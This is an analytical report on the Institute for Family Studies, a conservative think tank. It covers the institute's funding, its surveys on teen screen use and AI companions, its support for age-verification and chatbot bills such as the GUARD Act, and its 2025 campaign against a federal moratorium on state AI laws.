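# The Institute for Family Studies and conservative advocacy on AI and children

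## The institute and how it came to technology policy

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) is a conservative American think tank in Charlottesville, Virginia. It publishes research on marriage, fertility and child-rearing, much of it meant to promote marriage and two-parent families, and it briefs state and federal lawmakers on family policy. In 2022 it began proposing laws on children's use of the internet, and from late 2024 it extended that work to artificial intelligence.

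Brad Wilcox, a sociologist at the University of Virginia, founded the institute and was its first president. It began in 2009 and was called the Ridge Foundation until 2013, according to *Institute for Family Studies (IFS)*, an entry in InfluenceWatch's online directory of advocacy groups.

### Who runs it and who pays for it

Wilcox no longer heads the institute. The Institute for Family Studies' *Our People* lists him as senior fellow and director of the Get Married Initiative, the institute's marriage program. The executive director is Carter Skeel, formerly the chief fundraiser at the magazine *First Things*, who took over in the week of April 7, 2025. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *IFS Appoints New Executive Director, Carter Skeel* (2025), his predecessor, Michael Toscano, left the job after six years to work full time on the Family First Technology Initiative, the IFS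 program on technology policy.

Toscano works on technology with Jared Hayden, a policy analyst, and Daniel Cochrane, a senior fellow. Cochrane came from the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank in Washington, where he was a researcher at the Center for Technology and the Human Person. He works on AI and data governance, which he described to Toscano in *5 Questions With Family Studies* as partly about letting communities decide when and how companies collect and use their data.

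Richard R. Hough III chairs the board. The other seven directors on the 2024 tax filing, the latest available, are Jeffrey Adams, Rachel Swim Brough, Fred Clark, Wade Horn, Rebecca Horner, Andrew Krouse and John Stanley. None of the eight takes a salary.

That filing, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces, shows a small organization growing quickly. Revenue was $1,662,215, nearly all of it from donations, up from $1,366,757 in 2023 and $671,136 in 2020. IFS had seven employees and spent $1,382,325, of which about 15 percent, or $212,871, went to technology work under the program name "Electronic Opioids." IFS answered "no" to the form's question about lobbying, and Toscano calls its work "public education." The Institute for Family Studies' *Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts donations in 2025 at $2,975,405, which would be almost 80 percent more than the year before.

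Those donors are harder to identify because their names are withheld from the public copy of the filing, but some can be identified from grantmakers' own tax returns. Grantable's *The Institute for Family Studies*, a profile compiled from such returns, lists 11 funders that gave a total of $1.1 million between 2020 and 2024. The largest were the Vine and Branches Foundation ($300,000), the Diana Davis Spencer Foundation ($250,000) and the National Philanthropic Trust ($231,000), which manages giving accounts for other people. IFS raised just under $6 million in those five years, so the named funders account for less than a fifth of that total.

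The list is also probably incomplete. InfluenceWatch reports that the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, a major conservative funder, gave IFS between $50,000 and $150,000 every year from 2013 to 2024. Cause IQ, another nonprofit database, records one Bradley grant of $150,000. Gifts of that size would put Bradley among the top funders in Grantable's ranking, but it is not in the top four, even though the fourth-placed donor gave only $63,500. None of these grants has a documented link to the institute's work on AI.

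### Richmond and the survey of teenagers

Toscano traces the institute's turn to technology to 2019, when he and Wilcox held an event with several dozen mothers in Richmond, Virginia. He said the mothers told them "in no uncertain terms" that the biggest threat to their families was their children's addiction to electronics. He gave this account about six years later to Chris Bullivant in an in-house interview, *Putting Family First in Technology*. Toscano was explaining the origin of his own program, though a program called "Electronic Opioids" is consistent with his account.

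In August 2022, IFS and the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative institute in Washington, issued proposals for state legislatures. That October, IFS published a survey with the Wheatley Institute, a research center at Brigham Young University.

For *Teens and Tech* (Twenge, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,600 Americans aged 11 to 18 in May 2022. Respondents estimated separately how many hours a day they spent on social media, texting, gaming, video chat and online shopping. The researchers converted each answer to a number (3.5 for "3-4 hours," for instance) and added the five together, which gave an average of 10 hours and 4 minutes a day. The true time in front of a screen must be lower, because an hour of texting during an hour of gaming counts as two hours.

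The research focused mainly on family structure. Teenagers living with their married biological parents reported 9.0 hours of digital media use a day, compared with 10.9 hours for all other teenagers. Among those who used digital media for less than eight hours a day, 13 percent of each group scored high for depression. Above eight hours, the figure was 23 percent for teenagers with married biological parents and 31 percent for the others. Loneliness also rose with heavy use in both groups.

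The researchers adjusted the mental-health figures for sex, school grade, race and the mother's education, but not for family income or for how the teenagers were doing before they became heavy users. Because the correlation comes from a single survey, it can't show whether screens made these teenagers depressed, whether depressed teenagers turned to screens, or whether trouble at home caused both. The report's figures also seem to offer little support for its suggestion that the gap in hours arises because married parents set more rules. Among teenagers with married biological parents, 54 percent had a rule against devices after bedtime, compared with 50 percent of the others.

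Another result matters more for the laws that IFS later promoted. Among fifth and sixth graders whose parents had forbidden them a social media account, 38 percent used social media anyway. Among high schoolers the figure was 76 percent, although only 12 percent of high schoolers had parents who refused. If this many children get around their parents' rules, parents have a reason to want outside help, whatever one concludes about depression.

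### The laws and how they work

The Institute for Family Studies and the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC) published the August proposals as *Protecting Teens From Big Tech*. Wilcox wrote them with Clare Morell of EPPC, Adam Candeub of the Center for Renewing America and Jean Twenge, the San Diego State University psychologist who also led the Wheatley survey. The paper goes further on causes than the survey could, and asserts that random-assignment experiments show that social media is a cause of poor mental health. That claim is still disputed. TechFreedom, a technology policy group that opposes many of these laws, has told a federal appeals court that the evidence does not support the claimed harms.

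The first proposal on their list was age verification for pornography sites. A state would require any site in the business of hosting such material to independently verify that each visitor was an adult, rather than accept a typed-in birth date. The site could choose its method, such as a driver's license, a credit card or a bank payment. Each day of violation could bring a separate penalty, and parents could sue.

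Parental consent for social media rests on contract law, which is mostly a matter for the states. Anyone who opens an account accepts terms of service, which are a contract, so a state could forbid companies to offer such contracts to anyone under 18 without a parent's approval. The existing federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, is much weaker. It restricts the collection of data from children under 13, but a company is liable only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is underage, which gives it little reason to find out.

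The same brief proposed giving parents full access to their children's accounts and blocking minors from social media at night. It also proposed "presumed damages," money a parent could recover without proving how much harm a violation caused. As a bolder option, it floated banning minors from social media altogether.

States adopted some of the brief's recommendations within a year. In *Protecting Kids Online*, Morell, Candeub and Toscano trace parental-consent laws in Utah, Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas to the brief. They are crediting their own work, but Bloomberg reported that at least nine states had adopted IFS's social media recommendations, in a line IFS quotes on its *Family First Technology Initiative* page.

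App store laws came later and require the check before a user downloads an app. The company that runs the store establishes the user's age and asks a parent to approve a minor's downloads, so families do not have to deal with every app separately. Utah passed such a law in 2025, and Wilcox and the state's governor, Spencer Cox, defended it in a *Wall Street Journal* article. IFS also says it influenced Apple's decision to put age restrictions on apps.

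### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

All of this faced a constitutional obstacle. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court had ruled against a federal age-verification law, reasoning that filtering software would protect children with less burden on adults' speech. The 2022 brief openly suggested that a state pass a law to get that precedent reconsidered. Texas passed an age-verification law in 2023. It applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the content is "sexual material harmful to minors," according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, challenged the law.

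Wilcox filed the *Brief of Social Science Scholars as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondent* (2024) with Jason Carroll, Jonathan Haidt, Jean Twenge and Brian Willoughby. An amicus brief is an argument from someone outside the case, and IFS counts this one as its own work. The scholars argued that the facts behind *Ashcroft* were out of date. They said that smartphones had given children easy access to pornography, filters had failed, the material had become more violent, and newer research linked it to sexual aggression and poor mental health.

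On June 27, 2025, the Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the majority opinion, and Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, according to SCOTUSblog. The justices disagreed about how strict a test the law had to pass. Under "strict scrutiny," a government must show that it has chosen the least restrictive way to reach a compelling goal. The majority applied "intermediate scrutiny," which requires only that a law serve an important goal without burdening much more speech than it needs to. Howe (2025) reports in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites* that Kagan thought strict scrutiny obviously applied because she saw the law as impeding adults' access to protected speech based on its content.

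In its press release *SCOTUS in support of age verification for online pornography* (2025), IFS said it had provided much of the research and policy behind the Texas law, and it credited several partner groups. It now wants a national version, the SCREEN Act of Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican.

Critics of age verification object to it on free-speech and privacy grounds. The free-speech group FIRE and the libertarian Reason Foundation argued in the foundation's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* that adults who must identify themselves may decide not to read lawful material. Goldman's *Internet Law Professors Submit a SCOTUS Amicus Brief on Online Age Authentication* summarizes the view of eight law professors that online checks create serious privacy and security risks for adults and minors and raise publishers' costs.

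Wilcox and the other scholars on the institute's side answered the first complaint by telling the Court that the harms to children are "far more grave than any incidental 'chilling' of adult access." The majority also judged the burden on adults to be modest. The scholars' comparison does not address the concern that a database of driver's licenses could leak.

The Manhattan Institute, another conservative think tank, offered the better reply on privacy. Shapiro, Ketcham and Rosenberger (2024) pointed to newer methods in which an outside company checks the user's age and tells the site only that the user is old enough. They contrasted these with older systems that required people to upload an ID or a credit card, which are among the methods the 2022 brief had suggested. A law that lets each site choose its method allows the more private checks but does not require them.

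The ruling is also narrower than the people celebrating it implied. Sexual material is unusual in American law because adults have a right to some of it that minors do not. Most of what appears on social media or comes from a chatbot is protected speech for both. So lawsuits over social media laws have continued, and in January 2026 TechFreedom asked another appeals court to block Arkansas's law.

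### The federal bill, preemption and Section 230

In Congress, the main proposal on children and social media has been the Kids Online Safety Act. Its "duty of care" would require platforms to take reasonable steps in designing their products to prevent certain harms to minors. The two chambers disagree about it. In June 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass its own package with the duty of care removed (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). On August 5, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

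The duty would apply to chatbots only if the final text covers them, and a definition written for platforms where users post to one another could easily exclude a program that talks to one child at a time. Other bills may settle the matter. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes four proposals, aimed at addictive design and AI chatbots, that the committee advanced together.

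The House package also raises the question of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In a March 2026 summary, the office of Rep. Guthrie (2026), a Kentucky Republican, promised action on chatbots along with a "robust national standard" to address the "state-by-state patchwork of laws." Some federal laws set a minimum and let states go further, while others displace anything stricter. The difference matters a great deal to IFS because most of its successes have been at the state level. Its 2022 brief called the 1998 children's privacy law "arguably worse than nothing" because it preempted lawsuits under state law.

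In the same brief, the institute argues against Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. It says Congress meant to help companies clean up their sites by promising that they would not be sued for removing obscene material, but courts then read the law so broadly that companies escaped liability even for unlawful posts they knew about. The result, it argues, was "all carrot and no stick," because platforms kept the protection whether or not they protected children.

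Toscano applies that history to AI. When Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years, he told Bullivant that it was about to "repeat the Section 230 fiasco" by sheltering a powerful new industry before anyone knew what harm it might do. Section 230 protects companies from lawsuits over other people's words, whereas the proposed moratorium would have limited what states could regulate. His comparison rests mostly on how early both measures came in an industry's development, a concern for a group that spent years trying to undo the effects of a 1996 law. In May 2025 Wilcox and Toscano also signed a declaration on AI and children's safety that addresses Section 230 directly, urging Congress to remove any liability shield for content that AI generates.

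## AI companions and chatbots: the surveys, the argument and the bills

The institute's first research on AI was about romance rather than children. In 2024 it began asking adults about AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used to act as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. The three surveys that IFS or its senior fellows have produced on the subject include no one under 18. The main bill IFS supports would keep companions away from minors, so the case for it has to rest on other evidence.

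### The first two surveys

*Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* (Wang and Toscano, 2024) reported on a YouGov poll of 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 39, conducted between May 20 and June 7, 2024. One percent, or about 20 people, already had an AI friend. Another 10 percent were open to the idea, while 57 percent opposed it or felt uncomfortable with it. Among those neither married nor living with a partner, 7 percent were open to an AI romance and 71 percent were not.

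The brief's title used a more striking number, the 25 percent who thought AI girlfriends and boyfriends could replace real-life romance. The question asked how likely this was, so the answers don't show whether people welcomed or dreaded the prospect. The figure was 35 percent among people who watched pornography daily and 20 percent among those who rarely watched it. Wang and Toscano's conclusion mentions "pornography addiction," but their survey measured only how often people watched.

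The Wheatley Institute, IFS's partner on the 2022 survey of teenagers, published the second survey in February 2025. Its authors included Brian Willoughby and Jason Carroll of Brigham Young University, who are also senior fellows at IFS. IFS's *Counterfeit Connections* found that 19 percent of nearly 3,000 adults had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. That included 31 percent of men and 23 percent of women aged 18 to 30, and 15 percent of older men and 10 percent of older women.

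The 19 percent figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. The researchers recruited 1,000 extra young adults, and the age groups' figures average to 19 percent only if nearly half the respondents were 30 or younger. About a fifth of American adults are that young. Weighting each group by its share of the population would lower the total to roughly 15 or 16 percent.

More than half of the men who used AI for sexual or romantic purposes were at risk of depression on a standard questionnaire, almost double the rate among other men. Over 60 percent of the women who used it this way were also at risk. Willoughby and Carroll suspect that the apps offer a brief escape and then leave people more isolated, but the numbers would look the same if depressed and lonely people were more likely to try an AI companion.

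### "Secret Soulmates"

The third survey, *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), was a joint project of Wheatley and IFS, with Toscano as a co-author. It came out in May 2026 and covered 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen percent said they "often" chatted with an AI companion that acted like a committed partner, and 13 percent said they often roleplayed romantically or sexually with one.

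Of the regular users, 30 percent said their real partner knew nothing about their use. The headline claim that more than half hide at least some of their use includes 14 percent whose partners were "mostly aware." Without them, the figure is 41 percent.

"Often" was the top answer on a four-point scale, and the researchers could only guess that it meant at least once a month. They compared their 15 percent with Gallup's finding that 10 percent of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. Gallup's figure is easier to interpret because it covers a definite period, but it includes single people, so the two surveys don't measure the same thing.

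There are other reasons to treat the 15 percent figure as a rough estimate. The respondents came from online survey panels, with quotas for sex, region and race. Of the respondents, 15 percent described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, a much larger share than in most national surveys of young adults. The report also gives inconsistent figures for one of its main findings, the share of regular users who find it easier to talk about their feelings with the AI than with real people. The figure is 68 percent in the summary and 88 percent in the main text.

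The results on relationship quality were featured most prominently, and they are easy to misread. The researchers used a narrower group here, comparing the 9 percent of respondents (about 220 people) who often chatted and also often roleplayed with all the others, including occasional users. They adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance. The heavy users were more likely to be highly satisfied with their relationships, yet companion use supposedly "lowered" the likelihood of a stable relationship by 46 percent and of good communication by 40 percent.

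Those two percentages are changes in odds, although both the report and the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, a summary for general readers, call them changes in likelihood. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 70 percent chance of being in a stable relationship is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Cutting those odds by 46 percent leaves 1.26, or a chance of about 56 percent. Applying the 46 percent cut to the chance itself would wrongly give 38 percent.

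The probabilities that Willoughby and colleagues give elsewhere in the report confirm this:

| Outcome | Other respondents | Heavy users | Change in chance | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly stable relationship | 42.4% | 28.2% | −14.2 points | −46% |
| High-quality communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | −8.5 points | −40% |
| Highly satisfying relationship | 49.3% | 56.9% | +7.6 points | +36% |

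The "40 percent" drop in communication means that about 74 in 100 heavy users reported good communication, compared with 82 in 100 of the others. The gap in stability is larger, but "stability" here is a score on three questions. The report's summary links companion use to a higher likelihood that couples will break up or divorce, but the researchers did not follow any couples to see whether they did.

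Like the 2022 survey of teenagers, this survey collected answers only once, so it can't establish cause. People already thinking of leaving their partner may turn to a chatbot, and Willoughby and colleagues concede that the direction of cause is unclear. Researchers would have to question the same couples repeatedly to see whether their relationships got worse after one partner started using an AI companion.

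The higher satisfaction is awkward for the institute's case. The researchers propose that a chatbot soothes people after a conflict, producing a "fragile satisfaction" while the real relationship weakens. If that were the main reason, heavy users would probably be happier with how they and their partners communicate. But when the researchers examined the satisfaction questions one by one, heavy users were more satisfied only with physical intimacy. They also reported having more sex with their real partners. A simpler explanation seems to be that people with a strong interest in sex are more likely to roleplay with a chatbot and to have an active sex life. The IFS summary includes the soothing explanation but omits the detail about physical intimacy.

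Independent research supports the claim that emotional use of chatbots is common. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Some of them prefer the chatbot to people and would be unhappy to lose it. These findings are evidence of attachment, but like the IFS surveys, they can't show whether it makes people worse off.

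### What the case about children rests on

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) surveyed teenagers in 2022, but that was six months before ChatGPT was released. When IFS writes about children and chatbots, it mostly relies on other organizations' data. *AI Chatbots for Kids*, an IFS blog article by Emily Harrison, takes its usage figures from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology.

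Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) is the source of the best-known figure, which covers Americans aged 13 to 17. About half of them used companions regularly. Politicians have stretched numbers like these. According to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship," though teenagers who have used a companion have not necessarily replaced their friends with it.

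The evidence of harm comes mainly from lawsuits and bereaved parents. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Her family is one of several suing the companion service Character.AI for wrongful death, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee*. The Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* relies on a similar case, in which parents thought their daughter was texting friends while she was having sexual conversations with an AI companion.

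Lawsuits can bring out records of what a chatbot wrote to a child. If it engaged in sexual roleplay with a 13-year-old, no survey is needed to show that something went wrong. Such records support rules against sexual content and encouragement of self-harm more directly than they support a ban on friendly companions. The claims in a lawsuit are still allegations, though, and a handful of deaths can't show how common serious harm is or whether a particular child would otherwise have lived.

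To support the broader claim, advocates have to reason from what psychologists know about child development. Prinstein (2025), a psychologist, told senators that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act," because decades of research on adolescents already point to the risks. That may be a good reason for caution, but Prinstein was also admitting that the long-term studies don't exist yet.

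### Chatbots as rivals to the family

Toscano also makes an argument about child development. He holds that AI companions compete with the family and that their "infinite patience" can harm a child's growth, according to *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family (with Michael Toscano)*, a May 2026 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

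*Secret Soulmates* applies a version of the same argument to adults. Toscano and his co-authors attribute many of the benefits of marriage to spouses supporting each other and working through their differences. An AI companion has no needs of its own, so the user never has to give anything back. The company has designed the product to encourage attachment and longer use, even though the user seems to be in control.

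The argument about children is that they learn to get along with others by living with people who get tired, refuse things and expect an apology. A child who can always turn to a chatbot gets less practice at this and may come to find family and friends tiresome by comparison. A parent cannot be as patient as a chatbot, which is presumably why Toscano calls it a rival.

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) also lists disruption of children's social development among the harms of AI companions, so conservatives aren't alone in this concern. But a chatbot's patience isn't bad in itself, and most parents would welcome it in a math tutor. Whether it does harm probably depends on how much human company the chatbot displaces, and nobody has measured that over several years of childhood.

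The institute is responding to an idea that technology leaders have promoted openly. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the average American has fewer than three friends" and presented chatbots as a remedy, Quartz reported. IFS has directed its response more at this idea than at Zuckerberg. Its researchers call AI intimacy "counterfeit" and advise against using the words "partner" and "relationship" for it. They also point to the loneliness they found among users in 2025. That finding doesn't refute Zuckerberg, because if chatbots attract people who lack friends, as he expects, surveys will find that chatbot users are lonely.

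### The GUARD Act and liability

The bill on AI companions that IFS has endorsed by name is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in October 2025. *Support for the GUARD Act* (2025), from Hawley's office, lists the institute as a supporter, along with conservative groups such as Heritage Action and non-conservative groups such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

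The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026. The bill would ban companies from providing minors with AI companions that simulate personal relationships. It would also require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human and not licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

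Providers of companions would also have to verify users' ages. Jared Hayden, the IFS policy analyst, considers this the bill's main advance over state laws. In Compact's *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus*, he notes that California requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep companions from exchanging sexual content with users "known to be minors," but doesn't specify how a company would know. The 1998 children's privacy law has the same gap. Hayden argues that liability claims "cannot get off the ground" without a required age check.

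This is the institute's most developed argument on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective or dangerous products. It complements the declaration that Wilcox and Toscano signed in 2025 against any liability shield for AI-generated content. Removing a shield lets a family sue, and an age check makes it harder for the company to claim that it didn't know the user was a child. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that it caused a death.

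The bill may miss much of the behavior that worries IFS. Its first version could have applied to nearly every AI chatbot or search tool, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The amended version focuses on systems designed to simulate emotional or interpersonal interaction. But companion users in *Secret Soulmates* named ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, more often than any other platform. If the definition depends on what a product was designed for, a teenager could still use a general chatbot as a girlfriend. The fight over definitions extends to the states, where McQue reports that technology companies are pressing for chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products.

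A rival Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act from Ted Cruz (R-Texas) and Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii), relies on parental controls instead of a ban. Parents could set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. By August 2026 the bill had advanced out of the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026). IFS does not appear to have endorsed it.

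Sexual deepfakes are a separate problem, because the victim need not use AI at all. "Nudify" apps, for example, turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The institute's research has little bearing on deepfakes. *Secret Soulmates* defines AI images as ones that do not represent real people, which excludes deepfakes, and leaves sexual media based on a user's real partner for later study.

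### Objections to bans and age checks

The main critics address the bills rather than IFS, but their objections apply to what IFS supports. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that the bill is unlikely to survive in court because it restricts a wide range of speech based on its content. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on pornography sites offers only limited support for defending the bill. Hayden's article does not discuss the First Amendment.

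In August, Ambrose (2026) set out ITIF's alternative in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. A parent would mark a device as a child's when setting it up, and the device would signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Sites with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block the child. Nobody would have to upload an ID, and adults would notice no difference.

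This is a serious answer to Hayden, because a company that receives the signal knows the user is a minor. But the signal would protect children only if their parents turn it on, and even those children could borrow an unmarked device, much as many in the institute's 2022 survey got around their parents' bans on social media. An age check at the chatbot itself would be harder to avoid but would give users less privacy. EFF objects that the GUARD Act would tie that check to users' real-world identities.

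EFF also dislikes the parental approach. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the group in July, Mullin (2026) argued that the Cruz-Schatz bill would impose one system of parental monitoring on every family. Ambrose calls the bill flawed but praises its emphasis on parents.

The objection about parents' authority is probably the most uncomfortable one for IFS. ITIF and EFF both complain that the GUARD Act gives too little discretion to parents who want their teenager to use a companion, and ITIF notes that the bill has no provision for parental consent. IFS's main proposal for social media was to require parental consent, but it supports a ban on companions. Toscano's view of the chatbot as a rival to the family could justify the difference, but only if companions harm children even when their parents approve, which is the part of the argument with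 the least evidence.

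## The 2025 campaign against blocking state AI laws

IFS began 2025 hoping to govern alongside the technology industry, but by the end of the year it was fighting the White House over whether states could regulate AI.

### What IFS asked for

On January 29, nine days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, the magazine *First Things* published "A Future for the Family: A New Technology Agenda for the Right." Toscano wrote it with Clare Morell and Brad Littlejohn of EPPC, Emma Waters of Heritage and Jon Askonas of the Catholic University of America. The 28 signatories included Wilcox, Governor Cox of Utah, Heritage president Kevin Roberts and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass. IFS, EPPC, Heritage and the Foundation for American Innovation sponsored the wider project, according to Catholic News Agency's *Catholics back new pro-family agenda on technology and human flourishing*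 (2025).

The statement *A Future for the Family* (Toscano, Morell and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten principles, ranging from opposing radical life extension to reviving manned spaceflight. The principles name AI only once, in a list of threats to human sexuality that includes "AI sexual companions." One principle is to favor technology that makes workers more skilled over technology that replaces them, and another is to give citizens ownership of their data. None of the ten addresses whether states or Congress should regulate AI, a question that became the main dispute within four months.

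The statement was also an offer to the "tech right," the investors, executives and officials on the American right who want AI built fast and regulated lightly. The Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025) argued that pro-family and technology interests had jointly put Trump in the White House and now had to govern together. Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a similar alliance that February. About a year later, The New Atlantis, whose editor had signed the January statement, declared the alliance over in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*.

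In March, IFS sent the White House more specific requests, in response to a call for suggestions for a national AI plan. Toscano and Hayden (2025), in *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made five recommendations:

1. A President's Council on Technology and the Family, to advise the executive branch.
2. Regular "family impact and opportunity assessments" by federal agencies that fund or regulate AI.
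3. Family-focused goals for federal AI research, and people with expertise on families on the committees that direct it.
4. Aid and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation.
5. Protection of minors from AI-generated sexual abuse material, AI companions and other harms.

The assessments adapt language from a 1999 federal law. An agency would consider whether a research project strengthens or erodes marriage and parents' authority, whether it helps families do their work or hands that work to someone else, and whether it makes families richer or poorer. Agencies would report the results to the new council every year, but a bad result would not require them to change or stop anything. It is also hard to see how an agency would answer these questions about basic research, whose uses may be years away.

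The fifth recommendation, which is broader than its title suggests, is that sexual or romantic AI companions should not come to market in the United States at all. The GUARD Act would ban them only for minors.

### Work and marriage

The institute asks for worker aid because it believes men with good jobs are more likely to marry. Its main example is trucking. Toscano and Hayden cite research by Wilcox and Grant Martsolf, who found that truckers have relatively high marriage rates for working-class men, especially compared with men in health care, retail and food service. On this view, self-driving trucks would threaten families as well as incomes. Askonas and Toscano had written earlier that firing large numbers of truckers within a few years "would destroy millions of families."

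The claim is much stronger than the marriage rates can support. Men who are likely to marry may also be more likely to choose and keep a steady job, in which case trucking doesn't cause all of the difference. Not every layoff breaks up a family, either. But the narrower claim that losing a good job makes a man less likely to marry is plausible, and the remedies don't depend on the larger number.

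Most of those remedies use existing programs. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers hurt by foreign trade, expired in 2022. IFS wanted Congress to revive it and add a version for workers displaced by technology. The Labor Department would clarify that people in jobs at high risk of automation qualify for federal services for dislocated workers, and would fund short retraining courses.

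The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) overlaps with several of these requests. It directs the Labor Department to fund rapid retraining, help states identify eligible dislocated workers, and explain how states can train people before they lose their jobs. It also creates a research hub to study AI's effect on the labor market. The overlap doesn't prove that IFS influenced the plan. Retraining is a standard government response to layoffs, and Andrews reported in *White House unveils AI Action Plan* that the White House had taken extensive public comment.

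The requests distinctive to IFS fared worse. The plan's sections on AI research don't require agencies to assess the effects on families, and in November Toscano was still asking for a body like the presidential council. In *How Trump Can Save the Future*, published in Compact, he drew on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who described how the spread of markets provoked a movement to protect society from them. Toscano thought Trump's coalition included both supporters of that spread and people who wanted protection from it, but that only Silicon Valley was well represented in the government.

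By then he also wanted more for workers than help after a layoff. He proposed a national commission of trucking companies, drivers and unions to keep trucking "a primarily human craft," and a summit on automation with organized labor. These proposals would mean slowing or reshaping automation, which was much harder to get from an administration that had made AI dominance a national goal.

### The moratorium

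The fight over state laws began on May 22, 2025, when the House narrowly passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Under the moratorium, states could not enforce any existing or new law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, in the wording quoted by The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition.

Republicans planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, senators can't use it for provisions unrelated to the federal budget. In June, the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. Under a later version, a state that took a share of $500 million in new broadband and AI funding would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Opponents feared that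 states that broke the deal could also lose older, much larger broadband grants.

Many Republican senators had expected the Senate parliamentarian to rule against the provision, but it survived. On June 29, the Institute for Family Studies' *Young Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025) gave it "a very good chance of becoming law."

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then tried to negotiate protection for laws against child sexual abuse material and for her state's ELVIS Act, which forbids using AI to imitate artists' voices without permission. She and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted several kinds of law, including child-safety laws. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, pointed out that a law written to stop a harm from AI will often burden AI more than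 other technology. The exemption could therefore have failed to cover the laws it was meant to protect.

Blackburn abandoned the deal. On July 1 she offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1. Senators were less opposed to the moratorium than that margin suggests. Two days earlier even its opponents thought it might pass, and once the compromise collapsed, its supporters had little to gain from voting for a measure that was going to fail.

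### How much IFS contributed

IFS signed letters, wrote articles and ran a poll. Two of the letters went to congressional leaders, on June 27 and June 30. More than 130 organizations, most of them not conservative, backed the second letter. Toscano and Hayden published articles in *Newsweek* and *Compact*.

IFS was probably useful to the campaign because it was conservative. Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, quoted IFS twice in a list of reasons that conservatives disliked the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, apparently produced by the committee's Democrats, quoted IFS alongside the Teamsters union and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

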